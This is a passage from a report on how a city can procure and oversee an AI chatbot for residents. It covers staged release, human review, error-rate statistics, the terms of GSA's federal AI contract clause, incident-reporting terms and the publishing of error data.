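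**Staged release.** The city opens the chatbot to a few residents and widens access only if results stay good. Suppose the first 30,000 conversations are with residents of one district, staff check what happened to those residents, and the city pauses the release at the second serious error. A chatbot with exactly the permitted rate of serious errors would trigger a pause by bad luck about 4% of the time. One with ten times that rate would trigger a pause about 80% of the time, after harming a handful of people instead of the 30 it would harm over a full year. Staged release usually catches very bad chatbots early, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot meets the limit.

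**Human review.** A caseworker can approve answers on the riskiest topics before residents see them. If questions about deadlines and eligibility make up a tenth of the year's conversations, and each answer takes three minutes to check, review takes 1,500 hours a year, nearly one full-time job. If reviewers catch nine in ten wrong answers, serious errors on those topics fall by roughly 90%. The catch rate may drop over time because reviewers who see hundreds of correct answers in a row tend to stop reading closely. Staff can measure the drop by adding known errors to the queue. Review also delays answers, sometimes until the next working day.

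**Counting lesser errors.** Even a small pilot can measure wrong answers well. About 760 questions to each of two chatbots would be enough to distinguish one that is wrong 3% of the time from one that is wrong 1% of the time. But counting wrong answers may tighten the limit on serious errors less than buyers hope. Suppose 600 answers (3%) are wrong in a pilot of 20,000 conversations, and staff call the 600 residents and find that none lost anything. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of wrong answers could still cause a loss. That is 0.5% of 3%, or 150 per million conversations, the same limit the rule gives for 20,000 conversations without a serious error.

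Counting lesser errors costs less because staff make 600 calls instead of 20,000. The city can also combine its results with those from follow-up calls in other cities that define a wrong answer the same way.

### The federal clause on changing models

A pilot tests only the version of the system that ran during the pilot. GSA's clause is the most developed official attempt to deal with changes after that. A draft dated February 2026 was followed by a revision in June, which was open for comment until 3 August (Federal Register, 2026). GSA then issued the clause as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

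The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't cover AI that contractors use only internally. The final version gives the government three rights directly related to incidents.

- **Notice of changes.** The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that worsens bias, weakens safety guardrails, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs.
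- **Assessments.** The government can run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing.
- **Suspension.** The government can suspend use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

Seven days is a long notice period for a busy chatbot. The city's chatbot would handle about 5,800 conversations in a week, so if an update raised the serious error rate to 1,000 per million, about six residents would lose something before the notice was due. In the February draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change's effect, so a contractor that didn't check for effects could give notice even later. The duty also covers only changes for the worse. An upgrade that improves accuracy overall but gets one city's housing deadlines wrong might never trigger a notice,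 because the supplier sees an improvement.

Buyers therefore need to test a new model before it replaces the old one. GSA's February draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide the successor alongside the current model for at least 30 days before a major version change, and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this combination of notice, access to the successor and buyer-run tests, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. Cities can't assume this either. A city's test questions drawn from past incidents are most useful before a model change, because staff can run the whole set on the new version in a day and compare its failures with the old version's.

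The right to suspend is useful only if residents have another way to get answers, such as a telephone line the city has kept staffed. Ending the contract can also be expensive. When the government terminates for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $250,000 on an order of $1 million.

The open-ended assessment right has critics. It lets the government assess "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for political use than earlier drafts, but still left some. A city that borrows the clause can avoid the problem by listing the failures it will test for and the pass marks.

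### Does the clause require incident reports?

A separate paragraph in the February draft required a contractor to notify the contracting officer and file a form with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. The contractor then had to send daily updates until the matter was over and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

The final text gives contractors 72 hours to report a "material violation" of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. This doesn't show whether the final text kept the incident notice, because violations and incidents are different events. Passing government data to an unvetted subcontractor can violate the clause without causing an incident, and a hacker can get into a system whose operator has followed every rule. A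 federal buyer who wants incident reports should check its own contract for a separate incident paragraph and add one if there is none.

Even the February wording would have done little for a city worried about wrong answers, because it borrowed its definition of an incident from federal information security law. That definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and breaches of law or security policy. It would include a leaked case file but almost certainly not a chatbot's mistake that causes a resident to miss a deadline.

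The city therefore needs its own definition, and it can reuse the one it has for a serious error. A workable term would require the supplier to notify the city within 72 hours of learning that any version of the product, at any customer, had given an answer that caused someone to lose money or an entitlement, or had shown one person's data to another. The words "at any customer" matter most, because with them the city would get warnings from the supplier's whole customer base. The first notice can be partial, as long as the supplier explains the cause later.

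The term should also let the city terminate the contract if the supplier conceals an incident, while a supplier that reports on time would face only the ordinary consequences of the fault itself. The contract should require each conversation log to record which version of the system produced the replies.

Including these terms at signing is cheaper than adding them later. Under GSA's general rules, a contracting officer can add new clauses to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something in return. A city that first asks for incident reports in the third year of a contract will usually have to give something in return too.

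### From findings to actions

Once the city has the supplier's answers, the test results and any public records it found, it can refuse, approve with conditions, ask for more, or disregard the finding.

| Finding | Action | Reason for the file |
|---|---|---|
| The current version shows residents each other's files, and the supplier has no fix | Refuse | It fails a published requirement, however rare the event |
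| The chatbot misses a published pass mark and misses it again after the supplier's correction | Refuse | The city has measured the fault in the product itself |
| The chatbot passes its tests, but the pilot is too small to show 10 per million | Approve with conditions | Staged release, follow-up calls and a rule for pausing limit the harm |
| It sometimes gives incomplete answers on one risky topic | Approve with conditions | A caseworker reviews that topic, or the chatbot declines it |
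| The supplier lists incidents but not conversations by version | Ask for more | The count has no denominator |
| The supplier reports no incidents and relies on complaints to find them | Ask for more | A random check of past conversations could change the picture |
| A rival's chatbot failed, and nobody has explained how | Ask for more | The same fault may or may not be present |
| A rival's chatbot failed in a way this one can't, such as submitting forms | Disregard | The mechanism is absent |
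| One bidder has more recorded incidents than another, with no usage figures | Disregard when ranking | The gap may reflect use or publicity, though each incident may still suggest a test |

If officials disagree about the middle rows, the size of the possible harm should decide. A chatbot that gives incomplete answers about library hours doesn't need a caseworker to review them. If the chatbot covers eviction and the city has no staff to review its answers, the decision in the fourth row should change to refusal. The city should also set a deadline for each request for more information and treat a missed deadline as a reason to test the system or refuse it. Otherwise a supplier can get through the process by delaying.

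### Reporting back

A city that has done all this has the information it could not find when it started, incident records alongside a count of how often the system was used. The next buyer benefits only if the city publishes them. A useful entry is short. It might record that version 3.2 handled 74,000 conversations between January and March, and that staff followed up 4,000 at random and found 60 wrong answers and no losses. It would also record that 41 of the wrong answers came from last year's income table, which staff have since replaced. The entry contains no residents' data, and another city could use it to check its own income table the same day.

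Contract terms can stop a buyer from publishing data about a system's errors. GSA's February draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law required it. The draft also left technical data such as performance metrics out of its definition of government data, and according to the Wiley alert, the final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information". A supplier could argue that this wording covers conversation counts and error rates, and that they belong to the company. The city can prevent the dispute with one sentence in the contract letting it publish the number of conversations, the number checked, the errors found and their causes, for each version.

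Publishing has a political downside, since a city that reports 60 wrong answers will look worse in the press than one that never checked. Printing the number of answers checked next to the number found wrong helps a little, and it would help more if several cities published in the same format at once. A single city that closely follows 100,000 conversations and finds no serious errors can show only that the rate is at most 30 per million. If ten such cities run the same version with similar safeguards, their million conversations together can show that the rate is at most 3 per million, and an eleventh city could approve the chatbot with evidence that it meets a limit of 10 per million.
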